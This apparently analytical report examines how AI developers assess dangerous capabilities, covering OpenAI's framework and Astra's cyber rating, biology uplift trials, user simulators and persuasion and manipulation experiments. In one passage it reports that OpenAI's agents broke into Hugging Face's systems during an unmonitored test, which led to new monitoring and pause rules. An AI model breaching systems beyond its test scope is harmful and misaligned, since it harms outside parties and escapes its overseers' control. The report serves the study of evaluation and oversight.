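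Every model the framework covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated proxy tests with preset thresholds. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can conclude that the model has or has not reached a dangerous level, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might be expert testing, advice from specialists or a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

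The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it.

For biology, High means giving novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, the control group in a trial should have no modern AI. This also avoids the "boiling frog" problem, in which small gains from one model to the next add up unnoticed.

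The scheme's weak point is how OpenAI decides when to do a deep dive. OpenAI describes deep dives as periodic in the framework's introduction, but the procedure sets no dates. If no automated score crosses its threshold, the group may clear the model without a deep dive. Suppose ten models are dangerous and the automated tests flag eight of them. If OpenAI does deep dives only on flagged models, it will confirm all eight and never examine the other two. Its records would then show no dangerous models that the automated tests missed. Occasional deep dives on models with low scores would give OpenAI a chance to find such mistakes.

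### Why OpenAI called Astra's cyber ability Critical

OpenAI relied mainly on automated tests for Astra's biology rating and, as a precaution, treated the model as High. It gathered much more direct evidence about cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level based on preliminary evaluations. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

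A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model must exploit known flaws in the part of a web browser that runs code from websites. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because Astra's training data included information about old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

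OpenAI's security experts then tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety and checked the results, but did not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the browser version it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. A program that checked only whether the attack worked could have counted the first attempt as a complete success. Within 12 hours, Astra also found a way to take control of the operating system from an ordinary user account.

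The outside evidence was less clear. Irregular, a security company, reported that Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 hardest real-world challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own expert assessments covered one browser and one operating system, while the definition of Critical refers to "many" systems. The rating therefore involved some judgement, although caution was reasonable after Astra had successfully attacked the public release of a well-protected browser.

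OpenAI reached this conclusion 25 days after its first warning. It could move quickly because Astra could attack isolated copies of real software, and because the threshold concerns what a model does without human help. A laboratory trial with novices takes longer because it requires physical experiments and human participants.

### What changed in August 2026

Automated tests can also be dangerous to run. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the unreleased model responsible because it had underestimated the model's abilities, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

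OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes changes that mostly concern internal training and testing. Models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above must now have automated monitoring whenever they use tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI also requires stronger isolation from the internet and more evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

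OpenAI announced no change to the division between scalable evaluations and deep dives. The new rules make some automated tests more expensive, because monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. That increase is small compared with the cost of a trial, but moving the tests to more secure systems also takes time, and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described similar safeguards, from isolated research environments to monitoring after release.

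It is less clear who will carry out the tests. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's smaller trials

Anthropic has run shorter trials that fit more easily between releases. In its planning trial for Claude Opus 4, people with the model scored 2.53 times as high as people without it. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5 on a computer-based virology task, experts with the model did 1.97 times as well as those with only the internet. In 2026, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 on average with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.73. No plan in that trial was fully workable.

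Anthropic changed the tasks and the participants, and experts can achieve more on their own than novices can, so the falling ratios do not mean that newer models help people less. The maximum score also limits the ratio. If the control group averages 0.37 out of 1, the group with AI can score at most 2.7 times as high, compared with five times as high if the control group averages 0.20. To compare models, Anthropic would need to give similar people the same task each time and report the difference in scores as well as the ratio.

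Anthropic does not promise a trial for every model, and its system card for Mythos 5.1 relied heavily on automated tests and specialists' ratings. This saves time but makes the company more dependent on the assumption that results from an earlier model still apply.

Amazon's study of 527 people shows that even a fairly large trial can take place before a model's release if participants only write plans. Gupta and colleagues needed each person for one or two days, whereas Active Site's sessions added up to 156 hours per participant. Recruiting the participants and grading their plans still took a lot of work, so a study with a short task for volunteers isn't necessarily quick or cheap.

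### What company rules and laws require

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon all tie their release decisions to risk thresholds, but Gupta and colleagues note that the companies differ considerably in how they define and test those thresholds. They find that the frameworks broadly agree that uplift is dangerous when a model teaches non-experts as well as an expert would and its help makes a material difference to whether they can reliably produce and use a weapon. Most of these criteria concern what people achieve, but OpenAI's framework lets it clear a model on automated scores alone.

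OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In it, OpenAI commits to running automated proxy tests on every covered model before deployment. It says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has the capability. OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as expert testing and expensive outside evaluations, but sets no minimum number of human studies and no schedule for them. It therefore seems to believe that it can meet both sets of rules without running an uplift trial on each model.

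The document commits OpenAI to recording its reasons whenever it decides that a model's risk is acceptable, along with the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. A developer relying on an old trial could use such a record to state how much a new model's automated scores would have to rise before the developer would repeat the trial.

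## Whether test scores predict what people achieve with AI

A developer that relies on automated scores between trials assumes that people can do more with a model that scores higher. Evidence from 2025 gave reason to doubt this. According to METR's essay, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Yet models of that generation gave novices no significant advantage in Active Site's trial.

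Before a good score can become a result, the model has to know the answer. The person then has to draw it out with a suitable question and recognise it among everything else the model writes. Finally, the person has to carry it out. Let *k* be the chance that the model knows the answer, *d* the chance that the person then draws it out and recognises it, and *c* the chance of carrying it out after that. The chance of succeeding through the model's help is

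*k* × *d* × *c*.

An exam measures only *k*. With *k* = 0.9, *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.4, the chance of success is 18 percent. If a new model raises *k* to 0.99, the chance rises to only about 20 percent. If a model knows no more but copes better with vague questions, raising *d* to 0.8, the chance rises to 29 percent, but the model's score on an exam of clear and complete questions wouldn't improve.

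### Biology tasks on a computer

When a task is done entirely on a computer, a person who has the answer has little left to do. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* tested 57 novices on eight sets of such tasks. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had a science background and could program, and most of them did a single coding task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

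Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of being right that novices without it had, with a 95 percent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy was roughly three and a half times as high with AI, rising from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent.

Test scores would have predicted the direction of this result. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where models were already beating experts, novices scored 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. The AI group was ahead on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, a long virology design task, the researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

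The test scores would have been a poor guide to the size of the gain, because the models often did better alone than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 0.253 and models alone scored 0.492. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, they scored 0.422 and 0.605 respectively. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends testing people alone, AI alone and the two together, then dividing the joint score by the better of the separate scores. This ratio is 0.51 for the molecular biology test and 0.70 for LAB-Bench, where a ratio below 1 means that novices with AI did worse than the models alone.

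Novices with AI did beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, by 0.278 to 0.211. The researchers suggest that working back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended questions. But they stopped collecting data on this exam early because a few participants had found its questions online, so this exception is weak evidence.

On these tasks, some of the models' knowledge did not make it into people's answers. In the AI group, 83 percent of people tried to check the models' output, but they were not good at judging it. When they were completely confident in an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

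An attacker who learned to trust the strongest model, or gave it the whole task, might therefore do better than these volunteers. For work done entirely on a computer, the model's own score may be a better guide than the average novice's result to what a skilled user could achieve.

### Asking the right question

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, looked more closely at what goes wrong when people chat with a model. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, and recruited 650 people online for their main study. Each person answered some questions alone and others after chatting with GPT-4o or with Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. The researchers also put every question directly to each model 50 times.

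Part of the gap between models' scores and users' accuracy came from the exam format. Many exams require a model to reply with a single letter, and those scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely, as a chatbot normally would, the difference fell to 10 points. Developers could make this change at almost no cost.

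The remaining gap was large. Across questions, the correlation between a model's accuracy when working alone and its users' accuracy was about 0.45. If people had done exactly as well as the model, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94, rather than a perfect 1, because there were few answers per question. The model's accuracy predicted how much people improved with its help even less well, with a correlation of about 0.27.

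The scores put the two models in the right order, but the gap between the models was larger than the gap between their users. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama when each worked alone. Its users were only 9 points ahead of Llama's when they could go straight to the AI, and 5 points ahead when they had to attempt the question first.

To find out why, Chang and colleagues examined questions that a model always got right alone but its user got wrong. In more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the user the correct answer 36 percent of the time. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer. People had often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out information needed to solve a mathematics problem. Users therefore failed to get the correct answer from GPT-4o nearly twice as often as they got it but did not accept it. With Llama,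 the first kind of failure was more than three times as common as the second.

These people had a complete written question and could have copied it. A novice in a laboratory has to work out what question to ask, so getting the answer from the AI is probably harder.

Conversation sometimes helped as well. Some users correctly answered questions that the model almost always got wrong on its own, and in nearly half of those cases the model had given them the correct answer during the chat. Luck explains some of this, since each question had only four options. Still, these cases are another reason for caution when a developer uses a low score to rule out a danger.

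### Acting on the answer

In March 2024, Kopka, Wang and colleagues gave 600 people in Germany a real patient's description of symptoms (*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 2025). Each person decided whether the patient needed emergency care, a doctor's appointment or only treatment at home. They then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and decided again. The researchers had obtained the advice beforehand, so participants didn't have to question either tool themselves.

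Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2 to 64.5 percent. With ChatGPT's advice, accuracy went from 54.8 to 54.2 percent. The participants didn't ask any questions, so poor questions can't explain this result.

One reason may be that ChatGPT had little to add. In the systematic review *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, language models alone got 58 to 76 percent of such decisions right, compared with 47 to 62 percent for laypeople. The advice also seems to have made people too cautious. Most kept their first answer, but those who changed it usually chose more urgent care, and the share of home-treatment cases that people judged correctly fell from 16.3 to 8.1 percent. In separate interviews, some users complained that ChatGPT's answers were generic and, unlike Ada's, did not include how likely each explanation was. An exam that marks only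 whether advice is correct would miss these differences. People might have done better if they could have asked ChatGPT follow-up questions, and today's models are far stronger.

Professionals may not use good advice well either. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials with doctors. In an early one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. A 2026 trial found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with AI were not clearly better than AI alone. The later trials provide more evidence that AI helps doctors, but little evidence that doctors add much to what the model can do alone.

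Such trials are still unusual in research on health chatbots. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* (2026) found 96 articles on people using chatbots to look for health information. In most of them, researchers scored the chatbot's output or asked people about their views and habits, and few observed what people did.

### Where the laboratory novices went wrong

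Laboratory work also requires people to carry out the advice by hand. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is often skill more than knowledge. The first analysis of Active Site's trial seemed to support this. In the DNA assembly task, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials, and 56 of them were recorded as requesting the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 produced the right DNA. The other 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed at the lab work.

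Rodriguez and colleagues found a different explanation in the participants' notebooks. Many had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 people used the right pieces, and 29 of those also used a suitable method for joining them. Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, and only 17 had a workable one.

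The success rate in the AI group can be split accordingly:

29/77 × 12/29 = 0.38 × 0.41 = 0.16.

About 38 percent of the group reached a workable plan, and 41 percent of those 29 people succeeded at the bench. The original records implied a bench success rate of only 21 percent (12 of 56) among people with the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 percent as an upper estimate, since people with a bad plan might have failed even with a good one. The 29 may also have been more careful or more capable than the others.

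Choosing the pieces and the method needed no manual skill. The researchers picked this step because they expected AI to be especially useful here, but the conversations showed that the models often gave wrong advice. It is hard to tell whether the models lacked the knowledge or the novices failed to draw it out, and probably both happened. The researchers expected the models to answer correctly given enough context, but the 2025 models handled poorly written prompts much worse than the 2026 models do. The models had outscored virologists on an exam, but that did not ensure they would give good advice to a novice who asked an incomplete question.

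Planning tests can miss the same problem. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well models plan DNA work, gives the model one fixed request, so the model cannot ask what materials are available or revise its plan after a failed experiment. By the paper's own account, the test also doesn't directly measure whether a model improves results in the lab.

An automated test can also understate laboratory results, as it did in the robot experiments by Liu and colleagues. When a person passed an error message to the model, it consistently fixed the error in one try. The robot did the skilled handling, so carrying out the plan was much less demanding for the person than it was at Active Site.

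### What a new trial might find

The reanalysis makes Active Site's null result look more specific to mid-2025 models, whose bad advice stopped many people before their manual skill mattered. The result is therefore less reassuring about later models than it first seemed. Some people had taken it as evidence that the need for hands-on know-how protects against misuse. If that were the whole explanation, better models would make little difference, because they cannot do the manual work for a novice.

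Models' mistakes also tend to disappear quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released up to September 2026. They classed 22 findings as expired, with no more than a fifth of the original effect remaining, and another 17 as weakened. Most of the expired findings were about failures of ability, such as miscounting letters or inventing citations. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the trial.

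However, better advice does not show how many more novices would succeed. Suppose a new model gave all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan. If they succeeded at the bench as often as the 29 did, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32 percent) would complete the task. If those who had gone wrong in planning also lacked the manual skill, the number would stay at 12 (16 percent). The control group's rate was 18.4 percent, so the new model could provide anything from no uplift to a substantial amount.

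Even a rise from 18.4 to 32 percent, the higher figure, might not be statistically significant. By the earlier formula for trial size, detecting it with 80 percent power would take about 120 people per group, and Active Site's trial had about 77. The new model might also help with the lab work itself, or help more people get as far as requesting materials, which would make the effect larger. But DNA assembly was only one of three tasks people had to complete for the trial's main outcome, and better advice on it would not necessarily help them grow cells or produce a virus.

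The counts in the reanalysis also cover only people who had AI, so they can't show how much AI helped compared with the internet. To measure that for a 2026 model, researchers would need to recruit new novices for both the AI group and the internet group.

### Can simulated users replace people?

Recruiting people is expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the user. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to imitate the people in their study, using conversations about 237 of the questions, and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how strongly each method's accuracy on a question correlated with that of real users.

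| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, answering with a letter | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, answering freely | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Untrained simulated user | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Trained simulated user | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator predicted people's results less accurately than leaving out the user and letting the model answer freely. It made too few of the mistakes that people make, so it greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training corrected much of this, but for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly more accurate than the model's free answers.

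Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, found a similar bias in customer service. They asked 451 people to play customers in 165 tasks that normally use a simulated customer, and compared these people with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were too cooperative, giving all the information at the start and rarely objecting when the AI made a mistake. As a result, the AI succeeded more often with them than with real people.

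Some simulators still predicted success rates fairly well. With GPT-4o as the customer, the AI's success rate differed from its rate with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across levels of difficulty, while its success rates with different groups of people differed by 8.1 points. With GPT-5.1, a newer model, the difference from the rate with people was 17.2 points, so a stronger model does not necessarily simulate people better.

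Special training did not reliably help either. Four models that other researchers had trained to behave like users or people scored between 47 and 67 on a 100-point scale of overall resemblance to people, while the best general-purpose model scored 76. Chang and colleagues probably had more success because they trained their simulator on people doing the same kind of task. A developer who wanted to simulate a laboratory novice would first have to run a human study to get records of real novices working with AI.

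Combining user simulators may reduce the need for human data. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found large differences between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks, but simulators with complementary habits came closer to real behaviour when combined than when used alone.

For risk assessment, a simulator that is too competent will tend to raise false alarms rather than miss dangers. It might resemble a determined attacker more closely than a volunteer paid ten cents per correct answer does. But these simulators only hold conversations. That may be enough for some uses, such as playing someone an AI tries to persuade, but it can't show whether a novice with good advice would succeed in the lab.

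## Automated persuasion scores and experiments on people

A persuasive conversation consists entirely of words, so an AI's message can affect a user who has no equipment or manual skill. Researchers can run persuasion experiments online, with far more people than a laboratory trial could recruit, and check automated scores against the results. The worry is that someone could use AI to sway large numbers of voters or talk people into decisions that harm them.

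### How experiments on people measure persuasion

Researchers usually ask people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A model then argues for one side, and people answer again. A control group answers the same questions without the persuasive conversation, and the difference between the groups' final answers is the model's effect. Some researchers ask again weeks later to see how much of the change lasted.

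The control group matters because people often answer differently when asked the same question twice. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 Hebrew speakers discussed five policy questions with a chatbot or a person, or read paragraphs written by one or the other. People changed between 18 and 24 percent of their yes-or-no answers, depending on the group. Havin and Kleinman call this significant because the confidence intervals exclude zero. But the share of changed answers can't be negative, so ordinary inconsistency would also put it above zero. People often changed their answers after their partner had disagreed with them, which suggests some persuasion, but the study had no untreated group, so it can't show how much.

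*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) did include a control group. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults and tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. At that length, the roughly 91,000 conversations would have taken about 14,000 hours, not counting the questionnaires. Active Site's laboratory sessions could have taken up to 24,000 hours for only 153 novices.

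The number of people an experiment needs depends on what researchers want to know. To compare the average opinions of two groups, they need roughly

*n* = 2 × (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × *σ*² / *δ*²

people in each, where *δ* is the difference they want to detect and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Suppose *σ* is 20 points. With the same error risks as in the earlier formula for laboratory trials, about 50 people per group would be enough to detect a 10-point effect. Detecting a 2-point difference between two models would take about 1,240 people per group. It is therefore cheap to find out whether a model persuades people at all, but much more expensive to rank models of similar ability.

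### What makes a model persuasive

The most persuasive model that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which moved people's opinions by 11.8 points. GPT-4.5 moved them by 10.5 points and Grok-3 by 9.1, although both models are probably much larger. Across all the models, ten times as much computing power in the main stage of training was associated with a gain of only 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points in a direct comparison. The likely reason is a difference in post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model responds.

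GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. An automated test that scores only single messages would not measure this difference.

The researchers also gave some models information about the person they were talking to, such as age, political views and reasons for holding an opinion. This added only about 0.4 points on average. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence helped more, with an effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques from psychology, including appeals to people's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

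This suggests a very cheap automated measure, counting the factual claims a model makes. GPT-4o did this reasonably well, and its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the persuasion strategies, the number of claims correlated at 0.76 on average with the effect on people, and each extra claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But there were only eight strategies besides the simple instruction, and the interval for the correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the true relationship could be almost absent or almost perfect. A model could also raise its count by making things up.

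### Asking a model to judge an argument

Another automated method is to show a model an argument and ask whether it would change someone's mind. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, tested this on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and mark the replies that change their minds. Chen and colleagues collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one that had changed the poster's mind and one that had not, and asked eight models to play the poster and judge each reply separately.

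The models misjudged 41 to 46 percent of the replies, compared with the 50 percent expected from tossing a coin. Their agreement with the posters beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was between 0.079 and 0.178. GPT-5.5 did best and the older GPT-4o-mini did worst, so newer models may be improving, but even GPT-5.5's agreement with the posters was only slight.

Small changes to the instructions had a large effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged about 80 percent of the replies persuasive when it played the poster, but only about 20 percent when it predicted the poster's reaction as an observer. The true figure was 50 percent in both cases. A developer could therefore make the same arguments look dangerous or harmless by changing the point of view the model is told to take.

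Some errors are unavoidable in this test, because a reply that persuades one person may not persuade another. A developer mostly needs to know the average effect on many people, and random errors about individuals would tend to cancel out. But some of the models' errors were systematic. People responded better to replies that introduced new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave more weight than people did to appeals to expertise or personal experience, and less to purely emotional appeals, although the sample contained few of those. The models' verdicts matched one another much more closely than they matched people's, so averaging several models' verdicts would not remove the errors they share.

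### Letting a model play the audience

Researchers can also have one model argue with another that plays a person, and ask the simulated person the same questions before and after the conversation. This resembles a human experiment more closely than asking a model for a verdict does, but the results can be very different from those with real people.

Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, tried to persuade people to behave in more environmentally friendly ways, for example by using less single-use plastic. They recruited about 1,200 Americans and created a simulated copy of each from that person's demographic details and other traits. They also created 1,200 simulated people not based on anyone real. All three groups either read a fixed statement or talked to a chatbot. The table shows their intentions to act, on a scale from 0 to 1.

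| Participants | Before | After, adjusted | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.007 |
| Simulated copies of real people | 0.775 | 0.891 | 0.107 |
| Invented people | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.187 |

The adjusted figures account for differences in people's starting points, so they do not exactly match the average changes. The simulated copies exaggerated the average change about 16-fold, and the invented people exaggerated it about 27-fold. The simulated copies' answers about how much plastic they already used also shifted by 0.21 on the same scale, while real people's answers hardly moved. A short chat cannot change what someone did last month, so the models were probably giving the answers that sounded best.

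A simulation that exaggerates every effect could still be useful if it showed which approach works best. Doudkin and colleagues used 15,000 simulated conversations to choose four of seven strategies for their main study. Almost none of the four had a noticeable effect on real people. One of the strategies they dropped was presenting scientific information, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that facts and evidence worked best on people. The two studies covered different topics and measured different outcomes, so the simulation did not necessarily reject the best strategy. But researchers who relied on such screening would not find out whether it had, because they would not test the rejected strategies on people.

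The choice of simulator can also change which persuader appears most dangerous. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared three simulated audiences:

- an ordinary language model that played a person with a given opinion
- a language model that also received a map of how that person's beliefs were connected
- a belief-tracking simulator, which split each message into separate claims, treated each claim as evidence for or against particular beliefs, and updated their probabilities before a language model wrote the reply

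Five language models then tried to persuade each audience, as did a simple program that only repeated that the statement was true or false. The program ranked second of six at persuading the ordinary model, first with the model that had the map, and last with the belief-tracking simulator. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5's arguments left the ordinary model's agreement at 3 percent, while repetition raised it to 92 percent.

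Repetition probably would not persuade people better than the arguments of leading AI models, so two of the simulators seem to have failed a basic check. The belief-tracking simulator could still be wrong. Moore and colleagues tested only GPT-5 on people, so there is no human ranking to compare with the simulated ones. A language model judged the belief-tracking simulator's conversations to be about as humanlike as real ones, but that is another automated score. The three simulators were almost equally accurate at predicting how real people's beliefs had changed, with an average error of 0.143 for the belief-tracking simulator and about 0.145 for the other two.

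People's reactions also varied widely. Moore and colleagues tracked the opinions of 84 people through the conversation, and 44 barely changed their views while 40 changed them a lot. A simulator that behaved like the average person would not match either group, and the people who are easily persuaded may matter most for risk.

Despite these problems, some published risk assessments use models as the audience. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, tested ten models on two such tasks. The models succeeded in reversing another model's opinion in 82 to 99 percent of conversations, and in changing how a model voted 65 to 94 percent of the time. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest success rate on the first task and the highest on the second. Across all ten models, the correlation between the two rankings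 was only about 0.1. A developer could not use either test alone to identify the most persuasive model, even with other models as the audience.

The Shanghai team also trained a target model to resist persuasion. The same eight persuaders shifted this model's opinions by an average of 1.68 on the team's scale, down from 3.29 before the training. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from first to seventh among the persuaders and o4-mini rose from sixth to first, although some of the gaps between persuaders were small. These scores therefore depend on the audience as well as the persuader. If a developer updated the simulated audience between two releases, it could mistake the effect of that update for a difference between its models.

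### A score learned from people

One automated score helped models persuade real people. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with people to predict how much each reply would change someone's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. A small Llama model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

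The predictor's choices changed people's opinions, so it must have captured something real. It was also trained on data from a large human experiment, whereas the simulators in the other studies relied mostly on a language model's existing information about people. But with commercial models, the gain was only about 0.6 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter much. The experiment also shows that one bad actor with enough data could make a small, freely available model much more persuasive, so a low score on the original model offers limited reassurance.

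### Counting manipulative tactics

Some tests count how often a model tries to manipulate people, without measuring the effect on them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, checked whether such counts predict successful manipulation. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro.

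The researchers gave every model a hidden goal, such as making the person support a policy. In one group, they also told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they told it not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read cards that argued for one side. The results therefore show how much more persuasive the AI was than one-sided text. They are not directly comparable with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, whose control group saw no persuasive conversation.

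Akbulut and colleagues used an automated grader to detect eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. They used it only on the policy conversations, where they had checked its quality. It was 95 percent accurate on clear examples but only 57 percent accurate on difficult ones.

The grader found manipulative tactics in 30.3 percent of replies when the model was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it was not. Both versions changed more people's opinions on policy than the cards did. The difference between the two versions was not significant, although the extra manipulation could still have made the model slightly more persuasive.

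The type of tactic may matter more than the number of tactics. People were less likely to move towards the model's view when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned other groups or made people doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations. The model may, for example, have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons.

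The version with manipulative instructions was better at strengthening people's existing opinions about investments and at reversing their opinions about health. Manipulation may therefore work in some settings, but Akbulut and colleagues did not count tactics in the investment and health experiments, so nobody can tell whether the count would have predicted these results. The results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

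A count of manipulative tactics can still be useful. Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful in itself because it undermines people's ability to reason, even when it fails to change their minds. But the count doesn't measure how many people a model can persuade. Simulated users also make the count itself less reliable, since the model used manipulative tactics more often with them than with real people.

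### From opinions to actions

Human experiments measure opinions more directly than automated tests do, but opinions are themselves a proxy for harm, which usually lies in what people do later, such as how they vote or what they buy. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 people and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Of the 12 effects they analysed, ten concerned attitudes, one intentions and only one behaviour (whether people followed a persuader's advice in a quiz). Two of the 12 were based on people's ratings of how effective a message was, which Hölbling and colleagues warn may overstate real persuasion.

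Akbulut and colleagues measured behaviour as well as opinions, asking people to sign a petition, consult an adviser, or give up or risk part of their bonus payment. For each of the three topics, they tested two measures of belief and two of behaviour. The groups differed significantly on all six measures of belief but on only two of the six measures of behaviour. People who talked to the AI were more willing to sign a policy petition, but not significantly more willing to donate money to the cause. On health, the groups differed significantly in their opinions of the supplements but not in either behaviour.

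Even these actions only approximate real ones. The charities and supplements were fictitious, although participants did not know this, and the sums were small. People also acted immediately after the conversation, when its influence was probably strongest. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained. At that rate, a 10-point change would shrink to about 4 points, a substantial lasting effect for a nine-minute chat but much smaller than the immediate one.

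An average change in opinion is also a poor guide to how many votes would change. If people vote for a proposal when their support is above 50, a 10-point increase changes the vote of someone who starts at 45 but not of someone who starts at 20. The same average shift could therefore change many votes or none. Participants in experiments also agree to have the conversation, whereas most voters could ignore a political chatbot. To estimate the effect on an election, a developer would need to know how many people would talk to the AI, how many were close to changing sides, and what they would hear from everyone else.

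### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework covers only severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and the company said persuasion did not meet its criteria. It also argued that many of the problems persuasion raises need society-wide solutions. OpenAI said it would instead rely on its rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse, such as covert influence operations.

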